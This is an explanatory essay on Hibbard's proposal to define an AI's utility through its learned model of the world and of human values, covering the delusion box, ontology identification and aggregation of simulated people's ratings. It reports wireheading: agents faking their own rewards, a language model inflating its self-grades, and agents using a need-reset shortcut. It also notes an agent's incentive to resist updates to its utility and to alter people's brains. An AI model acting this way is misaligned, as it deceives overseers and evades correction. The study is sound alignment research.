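# Indexing a utility function to a learned model of human values

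## Agents, interaction histories and learned models

A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and an agent built around one chooses actions that make that number large. The function has to include whatever the designers want from the agent. Designers usually write this in themselves or send the agent rewards that stand in for it. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a less direct method in papers and a book from 2012 to 2015. Under his method, designers write only a procedure that finds the people in the agent's learned model of the world and scores possible futures by what those modelled people value.

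If people cannot write down their values, an agent's utility function could instead refer to the agent's learned model of those values. The designer must also choose whether to use people's present values or their future ones. An agent that scored the future by the values people will hold then could raise its score by changing what people value. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, therefore gave his utility function three separate histories as arguments: the one from which the agent learns its model, the one that the modelled people have lived through when they judge, and the possible future they are judging. His agent judges possible futures by people's present values.

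### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience, whose AI talks to all of its customers all day. The chief executive tells the AI to maximise profits, sees the danger, and adds that the AI should not harm anyone. It is unclear whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm, or selling people things they do not need. Being generous to everybody would also cause harm, because it would ruin the shareholders. To settle such cases one by one, the executive would have to understand the AI's model of society, which is far too large for any human to follow.

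People may also not know what they would write. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed psychological research and concluded that we have poor access to our own values. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed. The rest explained a choice they had not made, with remarks like "I like her smile" when the woman they had picked was solemn. Patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected also gave false explanations for their actions. One got up and walked because his right hemisphere had read the command "walk", and then explained, with his left, that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Work on the neuroscience of choice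 suggests that the brain runs several valuation processes side by side, one repeating whatever was rewarded before and another planning towards goals, and that these can favour different choices.

The photograph and hemisphere studies are evidence about people's reasons more than about their values. A man who is wrong about why he liked a face may still be right that he does not want to be poisoned. Hibbard relied on agreement about such basic preferences in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012), a debate over how hard the problem is. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.) He wrote that every reasonable person gives the lowest possible value to a history that includes human extinction. But he accepted that any written summary of human values would be inaccurate, and he compared the task with machine translation.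 Translation programs built on the rules that linguists had spent generations writing down worked badly, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage did better. Perhaps human values also have too many special cases to be written as rules but can be learned from examples.

The comparison with translation is encouraging but loose. A translation program can learn the right answers from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody has a text that pairs human lives with their correct valuations. Muehlhauser and Helm also had doubts about learning ethics from cases. They retell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network passed its tests but failed on new pictures. It had learned to detect shadows, because the tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy ones.

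In the dialogue, Hibbard replied that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation", because a machine may know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. That seems right, and it is why Hibbard needs the utility function itself to refer to the learned values. This requirement creates what he calls a chicken-and-egg problem, since learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has them. He proposes having one agent learn a model of human values without acting, and only afterwards building another that acts on it.

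### The agent and its histories

The mathematics needs few parts. At each of a series of time steps the agent sends an action *a* to its environment and receives an observation *o*. The record so far is the interaction history, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). Write *ha* for the history h followed by the action a, and *hao* for the same history with the observation o added. The agent has a probability ρ(o | ha) for each observation it might receive if it does a after h. Its utility function u(h) gives every history a number between 0 and 1. A discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less, so that utility n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as utility now. The value of a history is then

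v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The upper line adds the utility of the present history to the discounted value of the best next action. The lower line averages over the ways the environment might respond. Applying the two lines in turn gives the value of a history by alternating between the agent's actions and the environment's responses. After h, the agent takes the action a with the largest v(ha). Because u never exceeds 1, the sum is at most 1/(1 − γ), even if the agent runs forever.

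Hibbard illustrates the averaging with a robot guard that sees a gunman aiming at a victim. He assigns 1.0 to the outcome in which nobody is shot, 0.8 if only the gunman dies, 0.2 if only the victim dies, and other values to outcomes in which someone is wounded. With the probabilities he assumes, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. If the nine outcome values were different, the same calculation could favor holding fire. A utility function can also express rules by giving a history a lower score when the agent breaks more rules or more serious ones. It can express any set of preferences among histories that ranks every pair and contains no cycles.

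### The program that best explains a history

Marcus Hutter's universal agent, AIXI, provides a way to assign the probabilities. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every computer program that would have produced the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and averages their predictions. A program q that is |q| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. This preference for short programs is a form of Occam's razor. No computer can carry out the calculation, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish running. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes this as the main drawback of AIXI.

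*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) makes the problem finite with two changes. It replaces the average over all programs with the single most probable one, and it restricts the candidates to finite stochastic programs. These have a fixed memory limit, may make random choices, and always finish because they set the number of repetitions of each loop before it begins. Hibbard justifies the restriction by citing an estimate that the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, so a model of it doesn't need infinite memory. He prefers programs to tables of states because a program can use one function to account for many observations, much as a scientific law does.

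The environment model λ(h) is then the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. By Bayes' theorem this is the program that is most probable in the light of the history. (The 2012 paper has 4 in place of 2, because of the way it encodes programs.)

Hibbard's small example has two actions, a and b, and two observations, 0 and 1. The history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). One candidate program ignores the actions and, at every step, outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The probability that it produces 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another program could store the sequence 1, 0, 1 and output it, making P(h | q) equal to 1. But if this program is three bits longer, its prior is an eighth as large. Relative to the first program's prior, its prior times likelihood is 0.125,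 slightly below the first program's 0.128. Three observations are too few to trust either program. Over a long history the difference grows. If 800 of 1,000 observations are 1s, the random program gives the sequence a probability of about 2^(−722), while a program that stores the sequence needs roughly 1,000 bits for it.

Programs can also have hidden states. In another of Hibbard's examples, the program has two internal states and moves between them with probabilities that depend on the action. It can produce the same history along two paths, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2, so P(h | q) is their sum, 0.224. The agent never observes the path and can only infer which one is more likely, just as it can only infer what a person is thinking.

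λ(h) is computable because the agent only has to search a finite number of programs. For any history h, some program recites its observations. If that program is n bits long, it scores 2^(−n), and any longer program scores less even if it predicts h perfectly, so the agent can ignore programs longer than n bits. The number of remaining programs grows exponentially with the length of the history, however, and Hibbard says the procedure is not practical, so λ(h) is useful mainly as a definition for theoretical reasoning.

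Keeping only the most probable program can also lead to error, because a random environment can produce a misleading history that makes a false program the most probable. Hibbard proves a weaker result than a guarantee of finding the true program, and it applies to programs that eventually settle into a single set of states that can all be reached from one another. As the history lengthens, the chosen program and the true one come to produce every sequence of actions and observations equally often, at least when the actions are random. Two programs might match in this way and still differ in their internal states, and a model-based utility function, which a fixed procedure computes from the learned model, has to use those states.

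### Rewards, utilities and the delusion box

AIXI is a reinforcement learner. Each of its observations has two parts, ordinary information and a number called the reward, and its utility function is the latest reward, u(h) = rₜ. The reward comes from outside the agent, through the same channel as its other perceptions. In the general framework, the agent computes u(h) itself from the whole history and needs no reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) later made this rigorous, extending AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always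 waits gets nothing.

The distinction matters because an agent may be able to tamper with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this with a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent. The box applies a function d: O → O, which turns each real observation into the one the agent receives. The agent writes d itself, since each of its actions includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action on the environment.

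A reward maximiser sets d to report a reward of 1, the maximum, for ever. Ring and Orseau work out when it will do so. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the full reward of 1 when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will switch by the time it is more than two-thirds sure the box is real, and it can become surer by exploring. The agent is correctly maximising the reward its designers specified, but that reward does not capture what they wanted.

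This is usually called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Language models do a version of it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to grade their own answers and used the grade as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it.

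Capping the reward from tampering may not stop agents from tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a limited reward for relieving simulated needs, and some had an extra action that reset those needs at once. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Ring and Orseau's agents tamper because tampering is optimal, whereas on every layout Metoyer checked, solving the task earned more reward than any amount of tampering without solving it, and the agents failed to learn this. In the setting where Metoyer added a small penalty for each use of the reset action, the agents learned the task in every run.

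Removing the reward signal does not solve the problem either. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that receives no rewards and checks for itself whether it has reached its goal. It too uses the box, because it checks only its observations, which the box can supply. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it has nothing to learn from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard objects that it would still be prone to harmful side effects, such as taking resources from people. Most designers also want a machine for purposes other than seeking knowledge. In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed another response, the value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function is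 correct and treats its experience as evidence. Hibbard's response was to keep the utility function but have it score the state of the world that the agent infers from its whole history, including its own actions. An agent that remembers programming the box can work out that it produced the pleasant observations itself.

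## Defining utility through the agent's learned model

Hibbard's 2012 response to the delusion box defines utility in two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its interaction history. Then a fixed procedure, which the designers wrote before the agent observed anything, takes that model and returns a utility function. The designers of a self-driving car don't need this procedure, because they build most of the car's model themselves and can define its goal directly in terms of the roads and pedestrians in it. When an agent learns its own model, the designers can't define the goal this way in advance, so they have to write instructions for finding the right part of the model once it exists.

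Hibbard drew the idea of defining utility through a learned model from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He is judging the dogs in his mental model, and because he wants the real ones to be well, he would avoid anything that made the model inaccurate. Watching a film doesn't make it inaccurate, since he knows that films are make-believe and keeps them out of his model of the real world.

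### Scoring hidden states

The learned model q = λ(h) has internal states that the agent never observes. Let z be one possible sequence of those states, consistent with the history h. The procedure supplies a number u_q(h, z) for the history and the hidden sequence together. Since the agent can't know which z occurred, it averages over all of them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

The weights come from Bayes' theorem. For each z, the agent multiplies the probability that the model follows z, given the agent's actions, by the probability that z produces the observations in h. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all z. In the earlier example of a program with two internal states, two hidden paths led to the same history, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.224, gives weights of about 0.107 and 0.893. If the procedure assigns a utility of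 1 to the first path and 0 to the second, the history has a utility of about 0.107, regardless of how pleasant its observations were.

Overwriting the observations doesn't shift these weights, because h includes the agent's own actions. The model accounts for the overwriting, so the false observations are equally probable under every hidden sequence. Hibbard points out that a utility function that doesn't depend on actions cannot reflect the fact that the agent has blinded itself.

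The history that teaches the agent its model can also differ from the history it is scoring. Hibbard therefore writes the utility function with two arguments:

u_proc(h_m, h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h)

The agent learns a model from the model history h_m, and the procedure *proc* turns that model into a utility function. This function scores h, a longer history that begins with h_m. While h_m stays fixed, the agent scores every future it considers with the same function. Designers will want to recompute the function as the model improves, but the agent's current function may give it a reason to prevent the change.

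### Why the agent keeps observing

Hibbard works through an example world small enough to check by hand. It contains a variable s, which is either true or false, and two other variables that act as a counter so that s takes a new random value every four steps. The agent's single observation normally shows s, but the agent can set an action b to true and see a value it chooses instead. At each step the agent also bets on what s will be at the next step. Its utility function, which the designers wrote without knowing how this world works, gives 1 if the last bet equals "the environment variable that is observed" and 0 if it doesn't.

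The agent learns its model during a training period. If it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The learned model therefore contains a separate variable, s, for what stored the value, and the phrase in the utility function matches s.

An agent that keeps watching can predict s correctly on three steps out of four. On the fourth it has to guess, and it is right half the time. Its average score is

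(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

An agent that keeps b set to true has to guess at every step and averages 0.5. It can show itself the value it bet on, but this doesn't help, because the utility function compares the bet with s. So the agent keeps observing. (These figures suppose that the agent sees the current value before it bets on the next one. If it has to bet first, as the strict order of actions and observations in Hibbard's notation implies, the watching agent scores 0.75.)

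The agent only needs to look once per round, though, just after s changes. That tells it the value for the rest of the round, so on the other three steps it could feed itself any observations without losing a point. In Hibbard's other worked example, the hidden state has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its usual sequence, so even one step of looking away makes the agent's estimates a little worse.

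The argument fails without randomness. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict what will happen, and its utility function places no extra value on them. Such an agent is indifferent to whether it deludes itself. He relies on our universe being fundamentally stochastic, so that no agent can ever predict it perfectly.

Randomness alone may not give an agent reason to observe its environment. Hibbard explains generally that agents must sharpen their probabilities to maximise utility, but sharper probabilities raise expected utility only when the agent can act on them. If the agent could do nothing about a variable, its expected utility averaged over everything it might observe would equal its current estimate, so observing would gain it nothing. This condition is easy to miss in the example because the agent always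 bets on the variable it observes. An agent responsible for people's welfare would have more reason to observe people it could help than people it could not.

### Diamonds in an unfamiliar model

In the betting example, the procedure had to pick one variable out of three, but a procedure for serving human values has to find people, or their values, in a model whose structure nobody knew when the procedure was written. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, studies the much easier goal of making as much diamond as possible and finds that even this is hard. (In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.) Diamond is crisply defined as carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the article assumes the agent has unlimited computing power.

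Designers still face two problems. They may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, because physicists could discover something beneath quarks. They may also know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it. AIXI has the second problem, because designers can interpret only the output of its programs, such as a prediction of the next bits from a webcam. One accurate program might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation arises and predicts the webcam's output. To count the diamonds outside the program, a utility function would have to find that civilisation inside it and decode the civilisation's thoughts. The finite stochastic programs in Hibbard's framework have limited memory, but they need not organise it in a way that people would recognise.

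Designers might try to fix the representation in advance. Arbital describes an agent whose every hypothesis is a world of classical atoms, with a label of 6 on each carbon atom. The utility function measures diamond by counting the atoms labelled 6 that are bonded to exactly four others. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The simplest one that fits its observations is a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer. Its designers wanted it to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem.

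A goal defined through an agent's model could lose its connection to that model even without new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would change its representations whenever it found more efficient ones. Arbital expects these changes long before the agent discovers any new physics, so the problem could arise early in development.

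### Translating an old goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning in its new model. His paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offered a way to resolve such crises in small models. Suppose the designers wrote a utility function U for the agent's old model, and the agent now has a better model. Let φ be a function that translates each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, since one new state may resemble several old ones. The agent can then score a new state by averaging U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

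To find φ, de Blanc searches for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give roughly the new model's own prediction. The two models should also agree, after translation, on what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total. This total depends only on the pattern of actions, changes and observations, not on the names of the states.

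De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the two ends of the new corridor translated into the two ends of the old one, the second position into the old second, and the fourth into the old third. The middle position was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility function is therefore 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

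De Blanc suggested that programmers could write a utility function for one model they understand and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. This would specify Hibbard's *proc* as a procedure that finds the best translation from the learned model to the programmers' model, then applies their utility function. But the method covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says the computation is intractable for large models. In the corridor example, the old model was also nearly right, so we can't infer how well the method would work when a crude human model of society has to be matched with a far more detailed one.

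A good structural match can also settle questions of value without anyone noticing. Suppose the corridor agent's goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end. The same translation would give the fourth position a score of 1 and the middle position a score of about 0.5. The designers might have agreed that the middle was half as good, or they might have thought it worthless. Arbital makes the same point with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. People who learn that minds are made of parts have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the parts that humans have, and even complete knowledge of the chimpanzee brain would not settle that decision.

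The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. To do that, it has to find the programmers in its new model, and it faces the original problem again if its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms.

### Values that refer to people's own models

Diamonds exist outside anyone's head, but Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are harder to locate because they depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world. A latent variable is something a model infers but never observes directly. For example, our eyes receive light, and from it we infer the things we care about, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Wentworth shows that the problem remains even if the human is replaced with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs perfectly and always maximises expected utility, so it does not come from human irrationality.

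The problem comes from two facts that are hard to reconcile. People care about how the world really is, and would not be content with merely believing that others were happy. But the things they care about are items in their own world models, and some of those items may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, though there are no ghosts. An AI that plans with this person's world model will make bad predictions. If it plans with its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables the person's values refer to.

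How much this matters depends on which of a person's values depend on the mistaken concept. Someone who occasionally lights incense for ghosts has many other values that don't require ghosts to exist. If someone's ideas of honesty and duty all depend on the approval of dead ancestors, it is much less clear what the AI should do next.

Asking people to choose between outcomes doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If they show mass graves in a news report, the person ranks it low, and the AI may learn only that people prefer not to see mass graves in the news. The AI could instead ask people to rank its actions, but then they would have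 to predict what the actions will do. Some actions may not fit their world models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit the ideas of premodern thinkers.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied in a comment on Wentworth's essay that designers should not impose a translation from outside. If an AI has someone's values exactly right but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who doubts this has good reason to distrust the AI's plans. If the person trusts the AI's learned model, an AI that started from the person's own prior beliefs would come to trust that model too, so it would lose nothing by starting there. Demski concluded that an AI should learn people's beliefs as well as their values. Since human beliefs are often badly wrong, he meant the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, including their views about what to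 do when something they value turns out not to exist.

Demski's proposal leaves the decision about ghosts to the people whose values are at stake, which seems right. But the procedure then also has to find "the way this person would want to revise their concepts" in the learned model, which is probably harder than finding "this person" or "this person's health".

### How a procedure might find the right variables

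Hibbard's first answer is to describe the target by its relation to things the designers already understand. His other worked example uses two visible variables, each true or false, which run through a seven-step pattern. Two such variables have only four joint states, too few to track seven steps, so the model needs a third variable. The utility function refers to this third variable as "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard checked by computer that only one of the simplest sets of rules for the three variables reproduces the pattern.

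He acknowledges that the description is an assumption about the environment. It could match nothing, or match several variables. He expects designers of more capable agents to make valid assumptions and write flexible descriptions, and he offers the example of a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. This example is much harder than the one he solved, where the description mentioned only the agent's own observation channel, which the designers had built. "Healthy" describes something in the outside world, and two models that predict all the same observations may represent it differently or not at all.

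Another approach is to teach the match by example. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considered a system that learns to build bridges. Trainers could show it examples of successful and unsuccessful bridge-building and have it learn a classifier, a program that tells the two apart. If the classifier takes camera images as input, the system can get a success rating by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Trainers can add that trick to the examples of failure, but they can't anticipate every trick.

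The better version applies the classifier to the state of the learned model. The system infers what is physically happening in each example and learns which physical situations count as building a bridge. It should then reject the video trick, even if it has never seen it, because no bridge is there. This version also offers a simple response to an ontological crisis. When the model changes, the system relearns the classifier from the original examples, so the trainers don't have to label new ones.

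The examples always fit a second definition, "the situations that humans labelled as bridge-building in this training set", at least as well as the one the trainers had in mind, and they fit it better wherever a labeller made a mistake. Extra negative examples can't separate the two, because an example that humans labelled as a failure is a failure under both definitions. Demski suggests changing the form of the feedback, so that people could judge invented cases, such as a bridge going up in an imaginary world where nobody is labelling anything. This opens what Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own, because the system would have to explain the contents of its model in terms that people understand.

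More recently, *Natural Latents* (2025) gave mathematical conditions under which a concept, represented as a latent variable in one model, is guaranteed to translate into another. The bias of a bent coin is an example. Once we know the bias, one long series of tosses gives us no further information about another, and either series is enough to work out the bias to a close approximation. A variable with both properties is a natural latent, and the paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Wentworth had made a similar point about trees. We can learn about other trees by examining one, so an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice the pattern.

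This result applies to the diamond maximiser. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concepts are natural latents over those parts, they will still have counterparts in a new theory that explains the same parts differently. The theorem also gives a reason to look for such concepts inside trained networks, as interpretability researchers do. *Natural Latents* argues that a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will often represent these variables, because they are the smallest ones that carry the needed information. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The agents still have to work out which word refers to which variable, and the paper calls its conditions a first step. Some things people care about may not meet those conditions. For example, the suffering of a prisoner nobody knows about leaves few traces elsewhere,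 so other parts of the world may not reveal it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers methods that would automatically learn to read an AI's model from a limited set of human answers to objective questions. If such a method worked, and reading the model correctly required an understanding of human values, that understanding must have come from somewhere other than the answers. One reader first suggested that it came from assuming a true boundary exists. Another reader worried about methods that strongly prefer simple translators, because an accurate translator for a very large and sophisticated model may have to be complicated. Hibbard's rule for choosing environment models also favours short programs, so using it to choose translations could discard the correct one.

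### Using only the model's inputs and outputs

Hibbard avoids most of this search when defining human values. In his procedure, simulated people give their judgements in ordinary language, through the same channels that the model uses to predict the agent's observations. The calculation still uses the probabilities of the model's internal histories, but nobody has to interpret those histories. Hibbard takes this approach because he thinks a system can learn to predict human behaviour, but that humans do not know how to explain that behaviour by examining the model.

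Designers know what the model's outputs mean because they built the channels, which is an advantage over searching the model for a variable called "health". They don't have to locate concepts such as health or ghosts in the model, because the modelled people apply these concepts using their own judgment. The procedure still has to identify which answers come from which person, though Hibbard's agent learns from conversations with a known list of people, which gives it a lot of information for doing so.

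The procedure also scores a future by what people say about it, a choice that Demski treated as a mistake. This is close to defining a bridge as whatever humans label as one. The procedure avoids the narrowest version of the error because it uses new judgements about possible futures rather than looking them up in a stored training set. But it doesn't address Wentworth's example of an unnoticed genocide, since modelled people, like real ones, can judge only what they notice.

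Returning to the observation channel also brings back a problem that model-based utility was meant to avoid. Model-based utility scores hidden states, which false observations cannot change. If the procedure evaluates a possible future by what the agent's own cameras would show, a future in which the agent has tampered with those cameras may look better than it is.

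## Utility from the judgements of simulated people

In the simplest version of Hibbard's procedure, the agent uses its model to simulate a possible future and asks each modelled person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The average rating is the utility of that future. For young children and anyone else who can't judge for themselves, the agent asks their modelled parents or guardians.

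Because the people who answer have already lived through the future they are rating, the agent can raise its score by changing them. If a medical programme would lead people to answer 0.8 on average, and brain surgery that left everyone permanently content would lead them to answer 1, the agent would choose the surgery. Hibbard himself made this mistake in 2001, when he proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness, which he counts as another form of wireheading.

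His remedy is to ask people as they were before the agent could change them. Present-day people who explored the post-surgery world would presumably rate it far below 0.8, so the agent would choose the medical programme. He added the third history to his two-argument function to specify when the judges live.

### Rating a future from the present

Hibbard writes the three-argument function as u_human_values(h_m, h_x, h'). To compute it, the agent takes these steps:

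1. It learns an environment model q = λ(h_m) from the model history h_m.
2. It runs the model to the end of the evaluator history h_x, where it finds the people who will answer.
3. It runs a second copy of the model to the end of the evaluated history h'.
4. It connects the two copies, so that a person in one can explore the world in the other.
5. It records the rating between 0 and 1 that the person gives.
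6. It averages over the randomness in the model, and then over people.

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent connects the copies by treating the person's responses as controls, much like those of a video game. It uses them to choose what to observe in the copy that has reached h', and sends the resulting sights and sounds back to the person. This continues until the person states a number. The person explores only a short interval at the end of h', but the agent gets a rating for every step of a future in this way and adds the ratings, discounted by γ. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences matter. A rating ten steps ahead has about 35% of the weight of a present one if γ is 0.9, and 99% if γ is 0.999.

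One interview isn't enough, because the model is random and leaves some facts about people open. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that a woman, Ana, is cautious at the end of h_x and a 30% chance that she is adventurous. If she is cautious, she answers 0.8 in half of the simulated interviews and 0.6 in another 30%, and in the remaining 20% she runs out of time. The agent averages only the interviews that she finishes:

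(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.725

If the adventurous Ana averages 0.4, her overall rating is 0.7 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.63. The agent repeats this calculation for each hidden course the future might have taken and weights each result by the probability of that course.

Leaving out unfinished interviews is harmless if Ana runs out of time by chance. But a future might upset her so much that she couldn't answer, and then the calculation would drop her worst reactions and rate that future too highly.

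The model history h_m determines how accurately the model represents the world and the people in it. The evaluator history h_x determines whose values count, since the same person may answer differently at twenty and at sixty. Only the evaluated history h' varies while the agent compares its options. Hibbard's acting agent uses u_human_values(h_m, h_m, h'), so the judges are the people alive when the model is learned, and the agent's later actions cannot change their answers. The notation also allows a later h_x, for designers who want the agent to keep up with changing values.

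Hibbard is less clear about what the judges are rating, describing the number both as a value for the person's own life in h' and as a value for the world of h'. If people rate only their own lives, the ratings leave out the interests of animals and later generations, but if they rate the whole world, one person's dislike of how a neighbour lives lowers the rating of a world where the neighbour lives that way. Hibbard allows for both self-interested and altruistic ratings and expects the selfish ones to balance out.

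### Combining the ratings

Adding these ratings assumes that a 0.6 from one person means as much as a 0.6 from another. Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He adds them anyway because an agent that could not combine people's values could serve only one person, who would then be a dictator. He compares the common scale to the principle of one person, one vote. He also expects an average over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in individual ratings. This is reasonable for errors that vary from person to person, but averaging would not remove a bias that most people share.

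The comparison with voting is imperfect. As Hibbard points out, a person who gives every future the same rating has no influence on the agent. By the same arithmetic, someone whose ratings run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone whose ratings run from 0 to 1. People who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate, and accurate models of them would reproduce the exaggeration. Designers could stretch everyone's ratings to fill the scale, but then a person with almost nothing at stake would have as much influence as one whose life depended on the outcome.

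A plain average also ignores how unequal the ratings are. Hibbard considered an alternative based on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least well-off. The agent would score each future by its lowest rating, a rule known as maximin. He rejected the rule because the agent would then help only the least contented person, which even the most progressive societies don't do. A single person whom nothing could satisfy would also keep every future's score at the minimum.

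His compromise is to apply a function f to each rating before averaging. The function always rises but rises more and more slowly, so improving a low rating adds more than improving a high one by the same amount. If r_d is the rating from person d, and D is the list of people, the score is

(1/|D|) Σ_d f(r_d)

Hibbard doesn't specify f. One function that fits his description is f(x) = log₂(1 + x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It reverses the ranking of these two futures:

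| Future | Ratings from two people | Plain average | Average after f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| More equal | 0.5 and 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.56 |

This particular f provides only modest protection. Suppose a policy raises several people's ratings from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers one person's from 0.5 to 0. With plain averages, the agent adopts the policy if at least six people benefit, and with f, at least eight must benefit. A more sharply curved function would raise that number, but a large enough majority would still win with any f of this kind. Hibbard describes f as a protection for minorities and acknowledges the danger of trusting majorities, since the Nazis came to power in a democracy and slavery long survived under the American constitution. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he suggested that the agent might have to perform "semantic surgery" on the values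 by filtering out people's wishes to destroy or subjugate other groups, but his published function does not include this step.

The function f also makes the agent cautious on people's behalf, because the agent applies f before it averages over the ways a future might turn out. A guaranteed rating of 0.5 gets a score of about 0.58, while an even chance of a 0.9 or a 0.1 rating gets 0.53. The agent would therefore avoid the gamble even for a person who was indifferent between the two.

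### A fixed list of people

The designers compile the list D when they create the acting agent. If the agent counted everyone who existed in the future, it could raise the average by creating many people who were easy to please. With a fixed list, new people affect the score only by changing how the people on the list judge the world.

People who die stay on the list with a rating of zero. Suppose three people's ratings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.63. If the agent dropped the dead from the list, the unhappy person's death would raise the average to 0.9. Because the agent counts that person as zero, the death lowers the average to 0.6.

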